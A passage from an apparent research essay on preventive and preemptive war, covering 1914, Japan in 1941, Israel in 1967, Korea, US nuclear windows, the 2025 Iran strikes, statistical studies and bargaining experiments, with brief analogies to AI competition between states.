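Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It could mobilise about a month faster than Russia, and its war plan depended on that lead. Most of the army would defeat France in the opening weeks and then travel east by rail before Russia was ready. The plan was also meant to avoid a long war on two fronts, which Germany was likely to lose.

Russia was building railways towards its western border and expected to finish expanding its army by 1917. If Germany's lead shrank from four weeks to two, it would have two weeks less to defeat France before a large Russian army arrived. The plan might then fail completely, even if the German army was as good as ever. A modest gain in Russia's speed could therefore greatly reduce Germany's chance of winning.

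Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued during the July crisis of 1914 that Germany would "never hit it again so well as we do now", because the French and Russian armies were still expanding. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that if war had to come, it was better now than in a year or two. By Van Evera's account, Bethmann Hollweg thought the window was large enough to justify risking a war with Russia and France, but not starting one. He backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. In 1918 he said the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the army's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, "but not in two years".

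Austria gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia ordered its first military preparations two days later, before the deadline for Serbia's reply, and general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Levy, citing the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. So Germany, which had a preventive motive and a plan that depended on speed, was still willing to give up a little time to avoid looking like the aggressor.

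Once Germany mobilised, it could hardly stop. Its generals had decided in 1913 to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège by surprise on the third day of mobilisation, because the route into France ran past it. They hid this plan even from senior German civilians. Other governments thought of mobilisation as a precaution, and Russia's leaders took their first steps without knowing that German mobilisation meant immediate war. For the same reason, Britain did little to restrain Russia.

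Diplomats were meanwhile discussing a "Halt in Belgrade", under which Austria would occupy the Serbian capital and go no further. The British government and the Kaiser had endorsed the idea by 29 July, and the Russian foreign minister accepted something similar the next day. That same day Moltke argued that if Germany kept talking and the talks failed, it would enter the war under very bad conditions. Van Evera thinks a few more days would probably have produced a settlement.

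Russia was in a hurry partly because it understood Germany's position. General Nicholas Janushkevich, the chief of the Russian general staff, later said his government had believed that Germany was eager for war before Russia completed its armaments programme. War had therefore seemed inevitable, he said, and mobilising late might have been disastrous. His account counts against Fearon's claim that no European leader in July 1914 thought an attack was bound to come however the dispute was settled. But Janushkevich had an obvious reason to say this afterwards, since his advice had helped to start the war.

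Leaders on all sides in 1914 seem to have overestimated how much a day's delay mattered. General Joseph Joffre told French ministers that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed mobilising. Van Evera, who thinks defenders had a large advantage at the time, suggests the true figure was closer to a tenth of that. At that rate, France would have lost about 10 to 14 kilometres during a week of negotiation, instead of 105 to 140.

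Some scholars give less weight to speed and blame the war on German ambition, since many Germans thought their country deserved an empire to match its new power. Others blame exhausted or incompetent leaders. These accounts help explain why there was a quarrel and why the leaders handled it badly, but the Russian programme better explains why German generals preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, quotes the historian Niall Ferguson's view that the war was a gamble by the side that believed it was losing the arms race.

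Chadefaux also recalls that on 30 July the French prime minister, René Viviani, tried to reassure Germany by ordering his troops to pull back ten kilometres along the whole German border. The withdrawal made a surprise French attack less likely, but it did nothing about the Russian army that Germany expected to face in 1917.

### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought much of its oil from the United States. After Japan advanced into southern Indochina in late July 1941, the United States cut off the supply. Japan's stocks would last two years at most, and without oil its navy could not sail. At a steady rate of use, Japan would have used about a sixth of its stock in the four months between the embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

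Japan was also about to lose a temporary lead at sea. It had begun a secret naval expansion in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest only after France fell in 1940. By 1941 Japan had the stronger navy in the Pacific, especially after the Americans moved a quarter of their fleet to the Atlantic that spring. According to Van Evera, Japanese planners faced several deadlines.

| What would change | When |
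|---|---|
| Winter would stop protecting Japan from a Soviet attack in the north | Spring 1942 |
| The United States would finish reinforcing the Philippines | Early 1942 |
| New American warships would end Japan's naval lead | 1942 to 1944 |
| Japan would run out of oil | Mid-1943 at the latest |

Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told colleagues in September 1941 that Japan currently had a chance of winning but would become "increasingly weaker". General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, warned in November that "two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use". He feared Japan would become a third-class nation if it did nothing.

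Japan's Liaison Conference of ministers and military chiefs set itself a deadline of 10 October to decide on war, but missed it. On 23 October the army chief of staff said that they could not spare four or five days for further study. A week later two ministers asked for one extra day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if they had to meet all night. Five days of study would have used less than 1% of a two-year oil reserve. Van Evera finds no sign that the conference ever seriously examined whether Japan could win.

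Tojo also opposed exploring a compromise with Washington because arranging one would take too long. He expected the United States to use any agreement to grow stronger and then attack. The same commitment problem made even a good American offer seem dangerous.

The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 succeeded tactically but united the American public behind a war that Japan was very unlikely to win. Tojo and his colleagues considered how much oil they would lose by waiting, but not whether they might learn something that would change their decision. Japan's plans assumed that Germany would win in Europe, and by the spring of 1942 that looked more doubtful, so waiting might have led Japan to decide differently.

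Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that Japan fought because the United States controlled the supplies Japan needed to grow and could not promise to let Japan keep the benefits. They don't think fear of decline is a sufficient explanation. Japan's economy grew from 15% of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23% in 1940, so in the long run Japan was rising. It was also so weak that war was a terrible way to avoid decline.

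In a simplified version of their model, an investment of I produces output worth 2√I. A secure Japan would invest 1 and produce 2, for a net gain of 1. But if it expects to keep only a share p of the output, it will invest only p². The two countries' combined net gain is then 2p − p².

| Share Japan expects to keep (p) | Investment | Output | Joint net gain | Lost through underinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
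| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In the model, Japan's chance of winning a war determines how good a deal it can demand. War becomes unavoidable if underinvestment wastes more than fighting would. A weaker Japan gets a worse deal, invests less and so has more to gain from overturning the system. Powell assumes that peace preserves everything war would destroy, so in his model a state with very poor odds has little reason to attack. Monteiro and Debs drop that assumption, so a weak state, and even a rising one, may choose to fight.

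The two explanations are hard to separate, because the embargo both drained Japan's reserves and threatened its growth. Some other scholars emphasise Japanese overconfidence, which fits the failure to study the odds. Others emphasise officials in Tokyo and Washington who overstepped their authority. Still, Nagano's and Tojo's statements are strong evidence that the deadlines influenced when Japan attacked.

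American limits on China's access to AI chips differ from the 1941 oil embargo on Japan because chips keep working for years after delivery and are not used up like fuel. Losing access to new chips would hold back the growth of a state that is behind, as in Monteiro and Debs's model, but it would not set a date by which that state's existing forces could no longer move.

### Israel in 1967

On 14 May 1967 Egypt began sending troops into the Sinai desert, and it soon closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reservists, who made up most of its army. It could fight well enough but couldn't stay mobilised for months, because its economy would suffer with so many workers in uniform. Larger Arab countries could keep up a standoff for longer, so Israeli strategists had long believed that their country had to attack soon after mobilising.

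Other Arab armies were also gathering on Israel's borders. According to Van Evera, they would have doubled Arab strength over time, and Israeli officers estimated that each day of delay would add 200 casualties if war came. The officers also feared an Egyptian air attack. Moshe Dayan, who became defence minister during the crisis, predicted that Israel could destroy at least 100 Egyptian aircraft if it struck first, and said it would be "fatal for us" to let Egypt do so. The chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, thought the initiative would decisively affect how long the war lasted and how many Israelis died.

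Israel nevertheless waited three weeks, including an extra week to seek American approval. By the officers' estimate, that week would have added 1,400 casualties. The government evidently valued American support highly or doubted the estimate.

Israel used the last days before its attack to make Egypt relax. It sent soldiers on leave, and two days before the attack Dayan told reporters that it was too late for a spontaneous military response and that diplomacy deserved a chance. On 5 June Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197, leaving Egypt with 131 and Israel with 178. Egyptian air force officers had expected to lose at most a fifth of their aircraft in an Israeli first strike, which would have left them with about 308.

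The first-strike advantage in 1967 was therefore real, unlike the largely imaginary one that leaders saw in 1914. It is less certain that this advantage caused the 1967 war. The political scientist Alexander George, drawing on work by Janice Stein, thought the war resembled a preemptive one but did not quite meet the definition. Arab critics say Israel wanted territory. Van Evera himself thinks Egypt and Israel would probably have fought even if neither had gained anything by striking first.

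Israel's reasoning also mixes preemption with prevention. An Egyptian promise not to attack would not have reduced the growing armies on Israel's borders or its shortage of workers. An Egyptian withdrawal from the Sinai would have eased these problems, since Israel could have sent its reservists home.

### A fast advance in Korea

The slower side can also gain from striking first when a faster rival outruns its own defences. In October 1950 American-led forces under General Douglas MacArthur chased the defeated North Korean army towards the Chinese border. The pursuers moved so fast that their command and communications began to break down, and MacArthur had split them into two columns separated by mountains.

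Mao Zedong had planned to defend a line across North Korea and attack perhaps six months later, but he chose a surprise attack when he saw how exposed the columns were. China stopped issuing clear warnings, and its troops broke off contact to appear weak and released some prisoners with a friendly wave. By late November China had about 300,000 soldiers in North Korea, while MacArthur thought it had at most 71,000. The attack on 26 November led to what Van Evera calls the worst ground defeat in American military history.

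China's advantage came from MacArthur's haste and poor military intelligence. Had he advanced more slowly and in good order, China would have had much less to gain from a surprise attack. Secrecy also had a drawback, because a clear threat might have persuaded President Truman to stop the advance, though it would have warned MacArthur to prepare.

### American windows that closed without an attack

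After 1945, when the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not, some Americans thought their country should use force before that changed. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against an American ideal of never striking first. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

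There were also practical doubts about whether the American atomic monopoly would guarantee victory. The historian David Holloway describes a May 1949 report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The monopoly ended three months later, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

American rearmament created the next window. Defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Van Evera summarises the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on how policy changed as this spending built up American forces. In 1950 General Omar Bradley thought the United States might be in danger of losing a world war, and officials advised caution until the balance improved. From 1952 they were much more willing to take risks.

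In 1950 and 1951, American planners did not intend to fight a general war over Berlin, but by 1952 they did. They had also opposed sending American forces to Indochina if China intervened there, but their later plans included attacks on China itself. Over the same years, the Soviet Union, which had backed the invasion of South Korea, became more cautious.

In 1953 a presidential study group warned that time was working against the United States and recommended a more aggressive strategy, despite a substantial risk of general war. That September President Eisenhower wondered whether "our duty to future generations" might require starting a war at the best available moment, but he didn't start one.

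Van Evera counts the absence of war as a failed prediction of his theory and gives several reasons why war did not happen. American leaders expected heavy losses in a war and disapproval from their allies. Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in 1953, which made a later war seem less likely. Above all, the United States expected to fall from superiority to parity rather than to weakness. In Powell's model, if the US chance of winning had been 70% and was heading for 50%, the 20-point drop would have been too small to justify a war that destroyed a fifth of the value at stake, let alone a nuclear war.

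The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced nuclear war thought dominance was achievable or safe. But Trachtenberg's evidence shows that a window can be dangerous without leading to a deliberate attack. American leaders rejected preventive war but made commitments over Berlin that could have led to war.

Levy says that even a limited shift in power may provoke an attack if a rival is about to get nuclear weapons, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In China's case, the United States could have bombed a few nuclear facilities without trying to conquer the country. The Kennedy administration considered action against China and sounded out Soviet leaders about cooperating, but they weren't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let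 China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

American analysts had expected a Chinese bomb to make little difference to the military balance for some years, because China would have few weapons and poor means of delivering them. An attack also risked a wider war and would only have delayed the programme. Israel in 1981, by contrast, was a small country that believed a single nuclear weapon could destroy it. The same technical milestone can therefore justify an attack for one government and not for another.

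### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed large, accurate missiles with several warheads each, and many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability". They worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy the American land-based missiles in their silos and leave the president to choose between giving in and attacking Soviet cities, which would bring retaliation against American ones. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had said in 1974 that nuclear superiority was meaningless. By 1979 he was worried about Soviet superiority, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), and he predicted five to seven perilous years. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, objected that the idea was Western and that no Soviet authority had ever expressed it.

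Several panels had looked for a way to protect a new American missile, the MX, but none had produced a plan that Congress would accept. In January 1983 President Reagan appointed another, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, under the retired general Brent Scowcroft. Its report (1983) gave these figures for the American and Soviet arsenals.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
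| Land-based missile launchers | 1,047 | Nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | About 2,150 | Over 5,000 |
| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | About 5,000 | Almost 2,000 |
| Strategic bombers | About 330 | About 150 |

The commission judged that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos with only part of its land-based force. Aiming two warheads at each silo would use about 2,100 of that force's 5,000. If each warhead independently had an 80% chance of destroying its target, about 42 silos would survive. At 60%, about 168 would. Neither attack would hit the submarines at sea.

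Scowcroft and his colleagues therefore considered the American forces together. The bombers and silos protected each other because Soviet missiles took different times to reach them. A missile from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to reach a silo, while one from a submarine near the American coast could reach a bomber base in about 15. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the president would have about 15 minutes to fire the land-based missiles, knowing for certain that an attack was under way. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, most of the bombers on alert would escape. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the commission's conclusion that a force can make "a major contribution to deterrence" even if its survival depends on the other forces.

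The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 19 April 1983 Reagan endorsed the commission's recommendation to put 100 MX missiles in existing silos. The alarm had been about the vulnerability of silos like these. In *Notes and Comment* (1983), The New Yorker complained that the commission had not solved the problem but "simply erased it". That is a little unfair, because the commission agreed that the silos were vulnerable but denied that this gave the Soviet Union a way to win.

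Soviet records later cast doubt on the silo threat as well. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that the United States had seriously overestimated Soviet missiles and that the window "never existed". He also found strong evidence that the Soviet Union had neither the plans nor the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008), some American experts doubted the alarm at the time because no attacker could be sure that such a complicated strike would work. If Podvig is right, the commission was wrong about the Soviet missiles, but its argument about the combined forces still holds because it didn't depend on any silos surviving.

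The exposed silos frightened the Soviet side too. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials told interviewers that their high command had studied satellite photographs of American silos and found them poorly protected and close together. They said the high command concluded that the Americans must intend to fire the missiles first.

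Each MX missile carried ten warheads, so two Soviet warheads could destroy ten American ones. This made the MX a tempting target and gave the United States a reason to fire it early. The Scowcroft Commission also wanted the United States to be able to threaten Soviet silos, because it thought a one-sided Soviet advantage would be unstable. For the longer term, it proposed a small missile with a single warhead, ready by the early 1990s. According to the Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983), these missiles would greatly strengthen deterrence if they could survive an attack. The Soviet Union would have to use two warheads to destroy each one, and would run out first. The United States eventually deployed 50 MX missiles and cancelled the small missile in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

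## Statistical studies of preemptive and preventive war

To measure how often a closing window of opportunity or fear of attack leads to war, most researchers start with data from the Correlates of War project, which covers national power and wars between states since 1816. The project generally counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least a thousand battle deaths.

### Counting wars by motive

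In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter searched for preemptive wars, meaning those that began because one state thought another was about to attack. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), he found only three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on American-led forces in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The standard list at the time included 67 interstate wars up to 1980, so about one war in 22 was preemptive.

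With so few cases, how a single war is classified makes a big difference. Some scholars would remove the First World War because they think the great powers were mainly honouring their alliances, and Alexander George had doubts about the 1967 Six-Day War. Without those two, the share of wars counted as preemptive falls from 4.5% to 1.5%. Van Evera thinks Reiter's list is too short, and adds that even a few such wars matter because they have been so destructive.

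Reiter argues that the number is low because leaders know a crisis can push them into striking first, so they use diplomacy to avoid wars they don't want. RAND adds that governments planning an attack usually hide it, which leaves the victim little chance to preempt. Faster military operations would leave less time for diplomacy, which makes preemption more likely, but they could also make an attack harder to see coming, which makes preemption less likely.

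Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a much higher figure by counting both preemptive and preventive attacks in 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997. The databases label a state "revisionist" if it wanted to overturn the existing order, and Lindley treated all other states as content with that order. He reasoned that a contented state would attack a revisionist one only out of fear.

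| Attacker | Target | Wars | Lindley's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Contented | 53 | Not preemptive or preventive |
| Contented | Revisionist | 15 | Preemptive or preventive |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Unclear |
| Contented | Contented | 2 | Probably preemptive or preventive |

The share is therefore between 19% and 33%, depending on how many of the 11 wars in the last two rows are counted. To narrow this range, Lindley compared the attackers' strength using an index of population, industry, energy use and military resources. In the 53 wars of aggression, the attacker had on average 70% of the two sides' combined power. In the 15 wars he attributed to fear, the attacker averaged 45%. In the 11 doubtful wars, the attacker averaged about 52%, roughly what a mixture of eight fearful attackers and three aggressors would produce. Adding those eight to the 15 gives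 23 wars, or 29% of the total.

The last step assumes that weaker attackers act out of fear and stronger ones out of ambition, which is partly what Lindley wanted to test. The labels are also crude, because a state can want to overturn the existing order and fear decline at the same time, as Germany arguably did in 1914. The rule counts the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the databases treat the United States as the initiator and North Vietnam as the revisionist. Lindley kept such anomalies to avoid seeming to pick cases that suited him.

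Lindley's comparison of strength is still useful for thinking about states that have fallen behind. The attackers in the 15 wars were slightly weaker than their targets on average, so being somewhat weaker has not stopped states from attacking. These attackers won 47% of the time, compared with 66% for the aggressors. Lindley could not say how many of the 15 wars were preemptive, because none of the databases recorded how soon the attacker expected to be attacked.

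RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 that most analysts attribute at least partly to a preventive motive, including Japan's war with Russia in 1904 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. The First World War is on both this list and Reiter's. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, preventive wars look common if judged by the attackers' own reasons, since most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively. The totals of three, eight and 23 differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

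### Does an expected decline make war more likely?

To test whether fear of decline causes war, a researcher has to compare pairs of states that went to war with pairs that did not. Even a perfect count of preventive wars would not be enough, because the same fear might be just as common in peacetime.

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, studied two types of pairs of states, one of them consisting of major powers. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present, but it had no consistent effect.

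Finding that many wars involve a declining state doesn't show that decline predicts war, because decline may be just as common among pairs of states that stay at peace. If 60% of wars and 60% of peaceful pairs include a declining state, then knowing about the decline doesn't help to predict war.

Lemke's result might mean that decline seldom leads to war, or that his measure did not capture what leaders feared. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders fear decline in 20% of cases, and that this fear triples the annual chance of war from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. A researcher's measure flags 60% of the fearful cases but also 40% of the others. The chance of war would then be about 1.5 in 1,000 in the flagged cases and 1.3 in 1,000 in the rest. The threefold effect would appear as an increase of about 20%, which would be hard to detect in a sample with few wars.

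Bell and Johnson argued in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) that tests of preventive war need to measure how leaders expect power to change, not just how much power states currently have. They built a statistical model to forecast power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning rose, its rival became more likely to start a war against it.

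This is the most direct statistical support for the preventive argument, and it suggests that the choice of measure may explain some of Lemke's null result. But Bell and Johnson measured what a model would have forecast, which may not be what leaders expected. American officials in 1949 thought the Soviet bomb was still years away, and a forecast based on national resources would not necessarily have revealed their mistake. The risk of war can also rise and still be low. For example, doubling a one in 5,000 chance of war in a given year makes it one in 2,500.

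Ordinary forecasts are least informative about rare, very large shifts in power, which may be the most dangerous kind. In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), the greatest danger comes from shifts that are less probable but more extreme. Bas and Coe's formula helps to show why. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize per period. The state has no reason to fight over a certain 10-point fall in its chance of winning, because the fall is smaller than the two sides' combined cost of war. But at a discount factor of 0.95, it should attack if it faces a 20% chance each period of a 50-point fall, although the expected fall in the next period is also 10 points. Many forecasts about transformative AI also describe a shift that is improbable but very large.

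The same 2022 paper extends Lemke's data on major powers from 1816 to 1992 and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though it also makes fighting more expensive. This is rare statistical evidence about something close to endurance, though it concerns money rather than how long an army can keep up its tempo.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes make a better comparison with AI than wars in general, because an outsider may want to destroy the technology without conquering the country. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. (Kreps is the same Sarah Kreps who later wrote about the AGI race.) Three things made this more likely:

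- the two states had fought each other before
- the state with the programme was highly autocratic
- the two states had very different foreign policy interests

Fuhrmann's longer survey, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on such countries, several of them repeated raids on the same target. If each attacker-target pair is counted once, with allies as one attacker, the survey lists six pairs in which an attack took place by 2007 and seven in which a government considered an attack but dropped the idea.

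Most of the attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars that had started for other reasons. In 1977 Israel asked Iran to help attack Iraq's nuclear facilities, and Iran wasn't interested. Three years later Iraq invaded Iran, and within days Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's count, the only peacetime attacks up to 2012 were Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. That count depends on treating the American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of a continuing conflict.

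The dropped plans are just as informative. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant but did not get it. The United States considered attacking North Korea's facilities in 1994 but made a deal instead.

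Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded in 2010 that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, however, reports that American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation. The findings may differ because the 2010 study analyses attacks and serious plans together. A government may start planning because it feels threatened, then give up because of the consequences it expects. The factors that predict whether a state considers an attack may therefore be poor predictors of whether it carries one out.

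The number of targets and the attacker's strength matter too. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so a single raid could set back the whole programme. A weak state may have no usable option. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have felt threatened by South Africa's nuclear programme in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed it alone.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran. Its autocratic government made it the sort of country that others consider attacking. But Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also doubted that bombing would work, since Iran had spread its programme over many sites and might have hidden some of them.

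On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces. On 22 June the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel called its attack preemptive, but as an attack on a nuclear programme it was preventive, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to use.

The strikes fit the 2010 pattern fairly well. Iran was autocratic, and its interests clashed with those of both attackers. Iran and Israel had also attacked each other's territory in April and October 2024, which gave them a recent history of direct violence that they lacked in 2012. The strikes resemble the two earlier Israeli raids less closely, because several full wars had come before those. The attack went ahead despite the number of Iranian sites, which had been one of the main reasons in 2012 to doubt that it would come.

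The pattern helped much less with timing. Iran had been an autocratic rival of both countries since 1979, so two of the three conditions held for more than 40 years before the strikes. It is also hard to say whether the violence of 2024 was a separate cause of the 2025 attack or an early stage of the same conflict.

Israel and the United States were by far the stronger side. Both had nuclear weapons and aircraft that could reach targets across Iran, while Iran had to rely mainly on missiles and drones to hit back. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, which made an attack easier while they were still weak. This gave the stronger states a window of opportunity to keep a rival from getting a weapon they already had. The case looks more like Burdette and Demelash's scenario of a state protecting its monopoly on AGI than like a laggard attacking a leader.

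### Why there is no good base rate for AI

These studies can't be used on their own to estimate how often a state that is losing ground will attack. Lindley's best estimate is 23 preemptive or preventive wars in about 180 years, or one every eight years worldwide. His figure of 29% is the share of wars that were preemptive or preventive, not the chance that a closing window leads to war. To find that chance, one would also need to know how many windows there were. With 100 windows it would be 23%, and with 1,000 it would be 2.3%.

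Nobody has a reliable count of the windows in which a state had reason to strike early. Lemke, and later Bell and Johnson, compared pairs of states over many years. This method includes windows that closed peacefully, which a sample of wars leaves out, but only if the researcher can recognise them. According to Levy, that would require knowing how fast leaders expect to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they believe they can win now without unacceptable losses. Leaders' willingness to take risks and the military's influence also matter. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Such an aversion would be even harder to code.

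Some states don't arm because they expect to be attacked if they do, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Neither a shift in power nor a war then occurs, so the data may contain few examples of the shifts that other states would have fought to prevent.

Basic facts about the recorded wars are also uncertain. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz checked the 95 interstate wars in a later version of the list and found that more than 30% needed corrections to at least one key item, such as who started the war or how it ended. They also split large wars into separate contests. Treating the Second World War as a single event hides Japan's decision to attack the United States, one of the clearest examples of leaders attacking because they expected their chances to get worse.

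Even a well-measured base rate would be a poor guide to AI. Monteiro and Debs note that large, rapid shifts in economic power are exceedingly rare, so the past offers few examples of the sudden change that people fear from transformative AI. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them and could retaliate. Fuhrmann finds that governments have sometimes considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. But the only such attack he records was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed by a wide margin.

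The most likely early attacks on an AI programme might not appear in a database of wars. Israel's 1981 raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, far below the threshold of a thousand battle deaths, and a cyberattack on a data centre might kill nobody. The low frequency of preemptive and preventive wars is therefore weak evidence of how often states would try sabotage. None of these studies measures how quickly armed forces find and hit targets. Lindley's index of power includes iron and steel production but not computing power, so a state could fall badly behind in AI without its score changing.

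## Laboratory experiments, war games and simulations with AI models

In an experiment, the researcher sets each player's odds of winning and tells the players how those odds will change, so nobody has to guess what a declining state feared. Researchers have used three kinds of game to study early attack, and each holds different things constant. In paid experiments, volunteers face exact odds, costs and rewards, and the researchers change one of these at a time. In war games, every group of experts starts from the same story, but the players judge for themselves what is at stake and whether an attack would work. In simulations, AI models play under identical instructions and scoring rules, so differences in behaviour come from the models or the scenarios.

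### Paying students to face a decline

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper, modelled the preventive motive as a two-stage game and ran it with students in Nanjing. A rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the declining player accepts, the two bargain over another 10 in the second stage. If the declining player fights in either stage, all offers lapse, each player loses 5 tokens, and the winner takes 20. The declining player's chance of winning a fight is 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second. The rising player can never attack, so the declining player has no preemptive motive.

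Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, when a fight would be worth only 1 token. A declining player who cares only about average winnings should therefore always attack. This is the logic of Powell's condition, but the game is harsher than Powell's model, in which even a weakened state can still demand a share. In the game, a late fight cancels the earlier offer, so a declining player who has accepted 10 tokens can't gain by threatening to fight later.

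The researchers then varied the game in six ways. Students played 20 rounds, with a new random partner each time except in the version with a fixed partner.

| Version | Students | Should the declining player attack, in theory? | Attack rate in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 80 | Yes | 57% |
| Initial odds of 70% instead of 80% | 80 | No | 41% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 70 | No | 44% |
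| Two minutes of messages before each round | 80 | Yes | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 80 | Yes | 37% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 tokens | 40 | No | 27% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 token | 40 | Yes | 72% |

In theory, every rate should be either 0% or 100%. The students' choices shifted in the predicted direction when the odds or costs changed, but many students attacked when they should have accepted, and many did the reverse. Some of the unexpected attacks were responses to low offers. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the rising player offered all 10 tokens and so could do no more to keep the peace.

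| Version | Average gain from attacking instead of accepting all 10 tokens | Attack rate after such an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | −3 | 8% |
| Initial odds of 70% | −1 | 25% |
| Basic game | +1 | 47% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | +5 | 65% |

The attack rate rises steadily with the gain from attacking and doesn't jump when the gain turns positive. If governments behave similarly, a state just below a threshold such as Powell's might still attack, and one just above it might not. The small stakes probably made the threshold less sharp, since a token was worth about three US cents. Caution may also have mattered, because an attacker in the basic game had a one in five chance of ending the round 5 tokens down, which makes 10 tokens for certain look attractive.

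The rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. In the basic game, they gave away all 10 tokens in 54% of first stages, but when they reached the second stage, they offered less than half a token on average. The rising players could announce a second-stage offer in advance, but the declining players sensibly ignored these announcements.

The attack rate fell only to 44% when the announced offer was made binding, though this should have ended the attacks. Part of the reason was that in 42% of cases the rising player promised less in total than the 11 tokens a fight was worth. Declining players attacked 60% of the time after those offers and 32% of the time after better ones. Letting players talk freely worked better, although nothing they said was binding. These pairs often agreed to split the 20 tokens evenly, with either 10 now and none later or 5 in each stage. Rivals in AI may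 find it harder to reach a deal by talking, because they have no equally obvious fair split.

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested whether players who expect a longer future are more likely to attack. Pairs of students divided one dollar per period. One player in each pair was declining, with a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first period and 30% in every later one. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took every remaining dollar. After each period, the pair had a 70% chance of continuing in one version and a 30% chance in the other, with 36 students in each version.

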